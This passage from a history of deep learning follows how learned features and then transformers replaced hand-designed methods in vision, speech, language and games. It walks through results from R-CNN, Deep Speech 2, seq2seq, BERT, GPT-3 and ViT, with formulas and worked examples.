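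### Reusing the features

Very few research groups had a million labelled photographs of their own subject, but AlexNet mattered to the rest because the features a trained network had learned turned out to be useful for other tasks.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested this with OverFeat, a publicly available network trained on ImageNet. They ran each photograph through the network and gave the 4,096 numbers from its first fully connected layer to a linear support vector machine, the same learning algorithm that Dalal and Triggs had used to detect pedestrians. Only φ(x), the list of features, had changed in the formula, and every task used the same list.

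The PASCAL VOC 2007 collection tests whether a program can identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. The reused features scored 77.2 in mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding every example with few false alarms. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 71.1. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, the features reached 69.0% accuracy, against 64.0% for a system whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. The features also did well on species of birds and flowers, which require finer distinctions than an ordinary photograph collection does.

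The same method did well on almost every task, but it did not always beat systems built by specialists. Its best scores came after the group added cropped and rotated copies of the training photographs and rescaled the feature values. Without these steps, its accuracy on indoor scenes was 58.4%, below two of the hand-designed systems, and its flower result also fell behind. In a separate test on finding other pictures of the same object, the features were beaten on a collection of sculptures, and the comparison left out methods that check three-dimensional geometry.

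Girshick and colleagues showed that learned features could also beat hand-built ones at finding objects in photographs. In their system, R-CNN, a separate program first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. A deep network then turns each region, stretched to a fixed size, into 4,096 features, and a support vector machine for each category uses these to score the region. On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the popular deformable part model, which uses hand-built HOG features.

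A closer comparison is with a system that used the same region proposals but described them with visual words from several types of SIFT. That system scored 35.1%, while R-CNN scored 50.2% before a final step that adjusts the edges of each box, so most of the gain came from the features and their training. The older system used 360,000 numbers to describe each region. R-CNN began with a network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning it on the detection data raised the score by 8 percentage points. But R-CNN was not yet end-to-end learning, because its region proposals still came from a hand-designed program.

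The approach was easy to copy. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers. One, who had worked in vision after AlexNet, recalled that "every other paper" seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on some new dataset. Interviewees tended to give such work low status, but they also thought it useful for finding where a method fails.

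### Speech

In speech, deep networks first replaced a single component, the Gaussian mixture in each state of a hidden Markov model. A network can instead take several neighbouring slices of sound x and estimate the probability of each state s. Bayes' rule converts this into the quantity that the rest of the recogniser expects:

p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) / p(s)

Speech recognisers could keep their hidden Markov models, pronunciation dictionaries and language models. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft Research kept these parts and used deep neural networks to cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Thome and Wolf count speech as the first field where the revival took hold, a year before ImageNet. Many of these early systems still took spectral coefficients as input, so the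 networks learned features on top of ones people had designed.

Four years later, a group at the Chinese company Baidu removed much more of the toolkit. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei and colleagues, 2015) describes a network of convolutional and recurrent layers that reads a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each pitch over time, and writes characters. It has no pronunciation dictionary and no hidden Markov model. The difficulty is that the training data give the sentence but not the moment at which each letter occurs. The network therefore outputs a letter or a blank at every time step, and a fixed rule merges repeated letters and then deletes blanks, so that both "cc-a-t" and "c-aa-t" become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the paths π that give the right sentence y:

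p(y | x) = Σ_π Πₜ p(πₜ | x)

The group used essentially one design for English and Mandarin. The main change for Mandarin was an output layer with about 6,000 characters, and no one had to supply a list of Mandarin sounds or tones. In a small test of 100 short Mandarin utterances, the system got 3.7% of characters wrong, and a committee of five native speakers got 4.0% wrong. In English, the system did slightly better than paid transcribers on clearly read books, getting 5.3% of words wrong against their 5.8%. On real recordings with background noise, however, it made nearly twice as many errors as people did.

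Deep Speech 2 still combined the network's output with one part of the old system, a language model based on counts of word sequences, or character sequences in Mandarin. But a leading recogniser no longer needed hidden Markov models, which many specialists in Moore's survey had expected to stay in use permanently.

### Language

Pixels and sound are already numbers, but words are not. Networks for language therefore begin with a table that gives each word a list of perhaps 50 or several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts the table along with the other weights. Programs can also learn embeddings from unlabelled text by predicting a word from its neighbours, as the popular word2vec method of 2013 did. Young, Hazarika and colleagues (2017), in *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, give the probability of word i in context c in its simplest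 form:

p(wᵢ | c) = exp(vᵢ · v_c) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · v_c)

The vectors v are the embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors, so what a program learns about "apartment" also helps it with "house". But Young and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" sometimes get almost the same vector, which makes it harder for a program to tell whether a review is favourable.

In *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) tried to replace the feature templates described earlier with embeddings. They applied much the same network to several tasks, including labelling parts of speech and marking names. Young and colleagues credit it with outperforming most of the leading methods, which slightly overstates its results. On names, the network scored 88.7 with learned features alone, while the best comparable system with designed features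 scored 89.3. It moved ahead, to 89.6, once the group gave it a list of known names. In working out who did what to whom, it remained about two points behind. More importantly, one network came this close on tasks for which linguists had spent years refining separate templates.

Translation changed later but more completely. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two recurrent networks of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which has trained gates that control what the memory keeps. The first network reads the sentence and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers v. The second writes the translation one word at a time:

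p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This one formula replaced the phrase table, the model of word order and the separate language model. Five such systems, combined by averaging, scored 34.8 for English to French on BLEU, which measures how many runs of words a translation shares with human ones. A phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best system on the same test scored 37.0. The group also found that feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6. They thought this probably helped because it puts the first words of the two sentences closer together, so the network has to remember the first English words for fewer steps before translating them.

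Within two years, neural translation was good enough for a public service. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used one eight-layer LSTM to read the original and another to write the translation, with attention letting the second look back at every word of the original. In side-by-side human ratings, the system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based system. The ratings used isolated, simple sentences, so the gain may have been smaller on difficult documents. Still, methods that barely figured in translation research before 2014 had outperformed a system that had been in service for years.

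### Forty-nine Atari games

Games provided a test in which nobody supplied the right answers. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues of Google DeepMind trained a convolutional network to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The network received four recent screen images and estimated the value Q of each joystick action, meaning the total future score that should follow from it. Training reduced the difference between two successive estimates:

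( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Here, s is the current screen, a is the action, r is the change in score, s′ is the next screen, and γ is slightly below 1, so later points count a little less. Earlier programs for these games generally learned from features that people had designed.

The group used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for all 49 games. The network outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It did badly at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must carry out a long plan before earning any points.

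Each game had its own network, trained from scratch, so a network that had learned one game couldn't play another. All the networks used the same architecture and training method.

### Was it 2015?

In the results above, the first large gains came in 2011 for speech and 2012 for vision, so Fishman and Hancox-Li's date of 2015 for the first wave is late for both fields. Most entrants to the 2013 ImageNet detection contest had already switched to convolutional networks. We can't infer from a single result how quickly everyone else changed their methods, so it helps to count papers.

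*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to label the kind of method in each preprint from its abstract. Among the vision papers, the share with hand-crafted features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share with deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. Papers that disputed the need for hand-crafted features became unusually common in the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. No human checked the vision labels, and the abstracts came from a keyword search, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the fall in hand-crafted features is too large for labelling errors to explain.

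Deep networks spread to language research later. In the same study, recurrent networks peaked in 2016, at 43% of language papers on the relevant topics. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which algorithms are mentioned together in papers at the main language conference. Support vector machines were the most central in this network every year from 2008 to 2015. Recurrent networks and word2vec took over in 2016, and LSTMs held the top position from 2017 to 2019, although they first appeared at the conference only in 2013.

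Papers can mention an algorithm without using it. Support vector machines can be central to such a network because researchers compare every new method with them. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) separates mentions of algorithms by reason. It finds that papers using or comparing support vector machines declined after 2015, while papers that only described them became more common. This supports a turn to deep learning in language processing around 2015 or 2016. The linguist Christopher Manning wrote at the time that deep learning hit the language conferences with full force in 2015. That date is about right for its arrival in the field, but other methods were not yet marginal.

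Two studies give different dates for the shift to deep learning at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) finds that terms for convolutional and recurrent networks spread from 2012, while those for support vector machines, Bayesian methods and feature selection declined. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) looks for the broad outlook behind each paper, and finds that a Bayesian one, which treats learning as the updating of probabilities, dominated until 2015. The two findings are compatible, because researchers can adopt the vocabulary of a new method some years before it becomes the main way of thinking in their field.

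Older methods also stayed in use after they had left the front of research. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) finds support vector machines among the ten most used methods in every year from 2005 to 2019. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that in the sciences that apply machine learning, deep learning grew quickly only after 2015, and that logistic regression is still the most frequent technique in its whole collection of papers, at 11%. Hand-designed features disappeared fastest. The classifiers that had used them could often be kept, and R-CNN still had a support vector machine as its last step.

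### What was still different in 2016

In 2016, vision still relied on convolutional networks and translation on recurrent ones, a division that lasted until 2017, according to Thome and Wolf. The two architectures have different inductive biases. If φ is a convolutional layer and Δ is a shift of the picture, then

φ(x + Δ) = φ(x) + Δ

so that moving the cat moves the response by the same amount. A recurrent network assumes instead that order matters and that a running summary of the past is enough:

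hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the memory after step t. Knowing how to choose filter sizes for photographs was little help in keeping such a memory stable over a long sentence. The two skills were needed together only in mixed designs such as Deep Speech 2, which put convolutional layers below recurrent ones.

Within each field, people still designed a great deal by hand. They chose the number of layers, the units in each, the connections between them, the activation function and the learning rate, mostly by trial and error. In vision, better designs and hardware cut the ImageNet error by a further factor of three by 2015. The residual connection, one of the most important changes, adds a layer's input to its output and made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. Cardon and colleagues write that inventiveness shifted from modelling the data to designing the architecture, and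 that each new design got its own name. A French researcher who had worked on neural networks since before the revival told them that getting one of the new systems to work was "the job of a hacker", and that a system could have a hundred connected elements with ten options for each link.

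## 2017 to 2020: the transformer replaces other architectures in language

Recurrent translation systems had limited memory, because the first network had to compress every sentence into a list of the same length, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. They were also slow, because the memory hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁. A computer can't work out the memory after word 30 until it has finished word 29, and backpropagation has to go through the same steps in reverse. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). A graphics processor can handle many sentences side by side, but long ones soon fill the processor's memory.

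Attention was added to recurrent translation models in 2014 and relieved the memory problem. In 2017, a group at Google removed the recurrence and kept the attention, so that training could process all the words in a sentence in parallel.

### Attention as an addition

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the network's state at every word instead of only the last one. One recurrent network read the sentence forwards and another read it backwards. Joining their states at word j gave hⱼ, a list of numbers that describes the word and its surroundings. Before writing word i of the translation, the system scored each hⱼ against its own current state sᵢ₋₁ and took a weighted average:

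eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here, *a* is a small neural network that produces the scores. The weights α are positive and add up to 1, so cᵢ draws mostly on the words with high scores. Phrase-based systems had estimated which words correspond to which in a separate step. In the new system, the scoring network learned these correspondences without being given them, as it trained with the rest of the system. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight was on "Area" for "zone", on "Economic" for "économique", and on "European" for "européenne".

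Attention raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8, with the largest gain on long sentences. One test sentence ended with a doctor's rights "based on his status as a health care worker". The system without attention translated this as "en fonction de son état de santé", or "based on his state of health". A phrase-based system still scored higher overall, at 33.3. But the neural systems had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language, and on sentences without unknown words the attention system, after longer training, scored slightly higher than the phrase-based one, at 36.2 against 35.6.

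### Attention without recurrence

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. In its self-attention layers, the words of one sentence draw on each other directly. The program multiplies each word's embedding by three learned tables of numbers, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label that a search matches, and the value is the content that the search returns. For a whole sentence,

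Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ is a table of dot products, one for every pair of words. The softmax function turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to 1, as the formula for α above does.

For example, in the sentence "Anna hurt herself" with d = 4, the query for "herself" might be (2, 0, 1, 0). The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the example short.

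| Word | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

Anna's weight is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e¹) = 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The new description of "herself" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33), so two thirds of it comes from "Anna". The program does the same for the other two words. The three calculations don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

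Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, scores of 8 or −8 would be common, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. The softmax's derivative is then close to zero, a problem that tanh also caused in early networks. Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that this is why unscaled attention had worked poorly for large d.

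### Heads, positions and the cost of length

"Herself" may need to draw on "Anna" for its meaning and on "hurt" for its grammatical role, but a single weighted average blurs the two together. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned tables. The standard model describes a word with 512 numbers and has eight heads that work with 64 numbers each, so the total computation is about the same as for one large head. In a test on English-to-German translation, one head scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting, and 32 heads also did a little worse than eight. Vaswani and colleagues show examples in which a head appears to link the word "its" to what it refers to, though they picked the examples themselves.

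After each attention layer, a small network processes every word separately, and both kinds of layer have residual connections. The full model has a stack of six such blocks to process the original sentence and another six to generate the translation. The blocks that generate the translation also have an attention layer over the original sentence, much as in Bahdanau's system. Because the correct translation is known during training, the model can predict all its words at once, provided that each prediction uses only the earlier words. To exclude later words, the program sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In use, the model still generates one word at a time.

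Self-attention takes no account of word order. Without further information, "Anna hurt Ben" and "Ben hurt Anna" would give each name the same description. The transformer therefore adds a list of numbers for the position p to each word's embedding:

PE(p, 2i) = sin(p / 10000^(2i/d′)), PE(p, 2i+1) = cos(p / 10000^(2i/d′))

Here i counts pairs of entries and d′ is the length of the embedding. Each pair has its own wavelength, from about 6 positions to about 63,000. A table of position vectors learned from data worked equally well. The transformer has a much weaker inductive bias than a convolutional network, because it has to learn from examples that neighbouring words often matter more than distant ones.

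Because attention compares every pair of words, the number of dot products grows with the square of the text's length: 3 words need 9, and 1,000 words need a million. For n words, an attention layer takes roughly n²d′ operations and a recurrent layer takes nd′², where d′ is the size of each word's vector. When d′ is 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text.

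Other parts of a transformer grow only in proportion to length, and in large models they dominate for a long time. From the operation counts in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the cost of comparing positions, relative to everything else, comes to

n / (12d′)

In a model with d′ = 1,600 that reads 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the comparisons add about 5% to the computation. At 100,000 tokens, they would take five times as much computation as everything else. The quadratic growth therefore mattered little for language models in 2020, but became a serious problem when people wanted to feed in whole books. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting each word's attention to nearby words, and later designs such as linear attention and state-space models go further.

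### The translation results

The 2017 experiments used 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The smaller transformer trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the larger one for three and a half days.

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Operations to train for German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system of 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
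| Several such systems combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is stronger. The larger transformer scored nearly four points more than Google's single recurrent system for about the same number of operations, and it beat the best combination of systems by two points. In French it led the best combination by half a point, but the text of the paper gives its score as 41.0, which would put it slightly behind. The operation counts are estimates based on training time and the assumed speed of each processor.

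Like the transformer, the convolutional systems in the table could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training. But the transformer's self-attention connects any two words in one step, while a convolution connects only nearby words, so a signal between distant ones has to pass through several layers.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer, their translation model, on parsing sentences into grammatical trees. With little adjustment, it came close to the best specialised parsers. Trained on 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3, just below the 91.7 of the best comparable system. With 17 million more sentences parsed by other programs, it reached 92.7. According to the paper, only one earlier system did better, although its table lists two.

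### One network for many tasks

Deep learning had removed the feature templates from language processing, but people still designed a separate network for each kind of task. A system for answering questions usually processed the question and the passage separately, then matched them in extra layers. Systems for inference, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, had their own ways of matching. Taggers often put a conditional random field on top of a recurrent network. Some of these systems used pretrained word embeddings, or features from ELMo, a pretrained recurrent model, but the layers above were still specific to the task.

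In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, replaced those layers with one transformer, later known as GPT. OpenAI first trained it on over 7,000 unpublished books to predict the next token u:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

The language model in Jelinek's speech recogniser also predicted the next word, but from the two previous words rather than hundreds of tokens. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the weights on labelled examples and added only an output layer and a few marker tokens. Instead of designing a new network for each task, the group designed the layout of the input text. For natural language inference, they joined the two sentences with a marker between them. For multiple-choice questions, they joined the passage and the question to each possible answer in turn.

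GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It gained most on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 35.0 to 45.4, and on choosing the right ending for a short story, where accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. On a small inference dataset of 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of a recurrent network trained on several tasks at once.

GPT reads from left to right, so its representation of a word can't use the words after it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) lets every word attend to the words on both sides. Ordinary next-word prediction is then useless for training, because the network already has access to the next word. BERT instead learns to predict the original tokens at a random 15% of positions. Training replaces most of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, but because the marker never appears in later use, it swaps 10% of the chosen tokens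 for random ones and leaves another 10% unchanged. BERT also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

Self-attention made the extra matching layers unnecessary. If a question and a passage enter as one sequence, every word of the question already attends to every word of the passage. To find an answer within the passage, BERT needs only two new lists of numbers, S for the start and E for the end. With Tᵢ as its description of token i,

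P(answer starts at i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

In the larger BERT, S and E together have 2,048 numbers, while the network has 340 million. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

On GLUE, a benchmark that combines several tests of language understanding, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT and 68.9 for the best system before that. Reading in both directions accounts for only part of the 7.7-point gain over GPT, because BERT was also trained on about four times as much text and its larger version was three times GPT's size. A smaller BERT, built to match GPT's size, had about two thirds of the lead. On a test of marking names in text, BERT scored 92.8, slightly behind the 93.1 of a system designed for labelling sequences.

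Specialised networks soon fell out of use in research on these tasks, though LSTMs remained the most central algorithm in Wang and colleagues' counts of conference papers until 2019. In Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Anna Rumshisky calls language processing "sort of a latecomer" to deep learning and credits transformers with changing that. Translation had already switched to deep learning by 2016, so her description fits other language tasks better.

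### From fine-tuning to prompts

Even BERT needed a different output layer for each kind of task. Google's T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), removed that need by treating every task as text in and text out. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), T5 uses the same model, training objective and settings for translation, summarisation, question answering and classification. It classifies a film review by writing a word such as "positive", and handles tasks with a numerical answer by writing out the digits. Its pretraining task, filling gaps of varying length in text, has the same form.

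T5 still needed fine-tuning on labelled examples, often thousands of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which could perform tasks without fine-tuning. A user who wants translations writes a few English words with their French equivalents, adds a new English word, and lets the model continue the text, which changes none of its 175 billion weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this in-context learning, and distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot use by the number of examples in the prompt. GPT-2 had already attempted tasks without further training, but GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and larger versions made better use of the examples.

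GPT-3 came close to or matched fine-tuned systems on some tests but still performed poorly on others. The more important change for homogenisation was that GPT-3 could use the same weights for every task, whereas BERT needed a separate copy of the network for each task, with slightly different weights.

### Architecture, objective or scale?

The LSTM translators of 2016 and GPT-3 differ in architecture, training objective, amount of data and computing power, so the transformer may not account for all of the improvement. Some experiments changed one of these factors and held the others roughly fixed. The GPT figures below come from royalroad.pages.dev's summary of *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, and the BERT figures come from Devlin and colleagues.

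| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | LSTM instead of transformer | Average score falls by 5.6 points |
| GPT | No pretraining | Average score falls by 14.8 points |
| BERT, smaller | Reads and predicts left to right only | Inference falls from 83.9 to 82.1, finding answers from 87.9 to 77.8 |
| BERT | 24 wider layers instead of 3 | Inference rises from 77.9 to 86.6 |

At GPT's size, pretraining mattered more than the architecture. An LSTM with pretraining beat a transformer without it by about nine points. ELMo had also shown that self-supervised training helps recurrent networks. The training objective mattered most for finding answers in a passage, where a word's representation needs to reflect the words after it. Adding a recurrent layer that read in both directions closed part of the gap between objectives, bringing the score back up to 84.9.

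Size helped even when labelled data were scarce. On a collection with only 3,600 examples, the largest BERT scored 87.8 and the three-layer version 79.8. Kaplan and colleagues found a regular pattern in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With enough data, the prediction error L falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

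That finding concerns transformers of different shapes. When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, the LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The transformer therefore made better use of distant context, as well as training faster.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also seems to grow with scale, so the contributions of architecture and scale can't simply be added up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending their curves to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352 out of a 3,360-fold total gain from better methods. That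 is 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared published models and gave a much lower estimate for the transformer, a factor of 7, or about 20% of the gains over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues quote a factor of 60 from the same research, so the estimate is not very stable. Their own figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for how large it was in 2023.

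Data may account for more of the later progress than either of these studies suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The comparison starts with GPT-2, already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch from recurrent networks. It also used small models, for which careful selection of text probably matters more. Patel and Han argue that the main value of better designs was to make it possible to use more computing power, a benefit that measuring efficiency at a fixed small scale would not show.

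More recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that recurrence itself was the obstacle. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks in parallel by treating the steps hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) as one large system of equations. Their method guesses all the states at once and corrects the guesses with Newton's method, which needed only three rounds. It ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states step by step, and they used it to train modified LSTMs of 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that another redesigned LSTM reaches a lower error than transformers for the same computation. Both designs differ from the LSTMs of 2017, when researchers had no practical way to train a recurrent network with 7 billion parameters.

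## 2020 to 2023: the transformer moves into vision and beyond

By 2020, transformers had displaced recurrent networks in most research on language, but the best image classifiers were still convolutional. Several groups had added attention to convolutional networks, and others had replaced the filters with attention among nearby pixels. The second kind of network needed complicated engineering to run fast on existing chips. Alexey Dosovitskiy, who worked on convolutional networks at Google in Berlin, told Quanta Magazine that the results in language inspired his group to try something similar with pictures. The group decided to change the transformer as little as possible.

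### A photograph as 196 tokens

The obstacle was the amount of computation. Self-attention compares every pair of elements, and a 224 by 224 photograph contains 50,176 pixels. Treating each pixel as a word would take about 2.5 billion comparisons for every head in every layer.

The Vision Transformer, or ViT, compares patches instead. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list xᵢ by a learned table E and adds a learned vector pᵢ for the patch's position:

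zᵢ = xᵢE + pᵢ

From here on, the network handles patches exactly as a language model handles tokens. Each token again has 768 numbers in the smallest of the three ViTs, and 1,024 and 1,280 in the larger ones. The two smaller ViTs took their dimensions directly from BERT. The sequence starts with an extra token that belongs to no patch, and after the last layer a classifier predicts the image's category from it. BERT also has such a token.

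With 196 patches, a head makes about 38,000 comparisons instead of 2.5 billion. Doubling a photograph's width and height multiplies the number of patch pairs by sixteen, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues could barely measure the effect even in their largest models, because most of the computation happens in other parts of the network.

Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related, that they lie on a two-dimensional grid, and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. ViT drops most of these assumptions. Even its first attention layer can connect any two patches of the image, and before training its position vectors don't indicate which patches are neighbours. People supply the two-dimensional structure only when they cut the image into patches, and again if they stretch the position vectors to fit a larger image. The third assumption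 partly survives, because the small network after each attention layer processes every patch in the same way.

During training, the model learns some of the spatial structure that its design leaves out. Patches in the same row or column end up with similar position vectors. In the lowest layers, some heads attend to most of the image, while others attend only to nearby patches, much like a small convolutional filter.

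Position information made surprisingly little difference to a ViT's accuracy. In a quick test with five labelled examples per ImageNet category, a ViT with position vectors got 64.2% right, and one without them got 61.4%. Without position vectors, a ViT gives the same output for a photograph as for its patches in shuffled order, much like the old bag of visual words. Position vectors designed for two dimensions did no better than ones that numbered the patches in order.

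### How much data it needed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three collections of labelled photographs and fine-tuned each on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the model's first guess was right. This measure is stricter than the one used in the 2012 contest, which allowed five guesses.

| Pretraining data | Photographs | 86 million parameters | 307 million | 632 million |
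|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M, private to Google | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, and both were a few points behind ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) of comparable size. With more data, the ViTs overtook the ResNets. The group also trained on random subsets of JFT, this time without extra measures against memorisation. A ViT did much worse than a ResNet of about the same speed when trained on 9 million photographs, but better when trained on 90 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

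The best ViT scored 88.55% after pretraining that took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips. The leading convolutional network had scored 88.5% after 12,300 core-days. Quanta Magazine reported ViT's accuracy as over 90%, which matches only its 90.72% score on corrected labels.

Those two systems differed in much more than architecture, so the group also pretrained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids on JFT under similar conditions. On average over five datasets, the ViTs needed two to four times less computation than the ResNets for the same accuracy. One ViT reached 87.1% on ImageNet with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about half the 3.3 × 10²¹ that a ResNet needed for 87.2%. The hybrids, which passed a photograph through part of a ResNet before the transformer, did best when computation was limited. One scored 84.9% with half the operations that a pure ViT needed for 84.2%, but this advantage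 disappeared in the larger models.

Very few groups had 300 million labelled photographs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes an earlier worry that laboratories without large computing infrastructure could contribute little to this research if the problem had no solution.

### Training a ViT on ImageNet alone

Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) ended this worry with *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They kept the architecture of the smallest ViT but changed how they trained it. Using only ImageNet data, they raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. Training the new model, which they called DeiT, took 53 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, plus 20 hours of fine-tuning on larger photographs.

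Much of the improvement came from altering the photographs more heavily than before. One technique blends two photographs, and another pastes a piece of one photograph into another. Removing both techniques lowered accuracy before fine-tuning from 81.8% to 75.8%. The transformer was also sensitive to the optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into changes of the weights. Replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent, which most convolutional networks used, lowered accuracy to 74.5%. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) cites a later study by Steiner and colleagues in which well-chosen alterations and regularisation generally cut the data a ViT needed by a factor of ten.

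Touvron and colleagues then gave the transformer a teacher, a second network that had already learned the task. For each photograph the student had to match both the true label y and the teacher's answer yₜ:

L = −½ log p(y) − ½ log p(yₜ)

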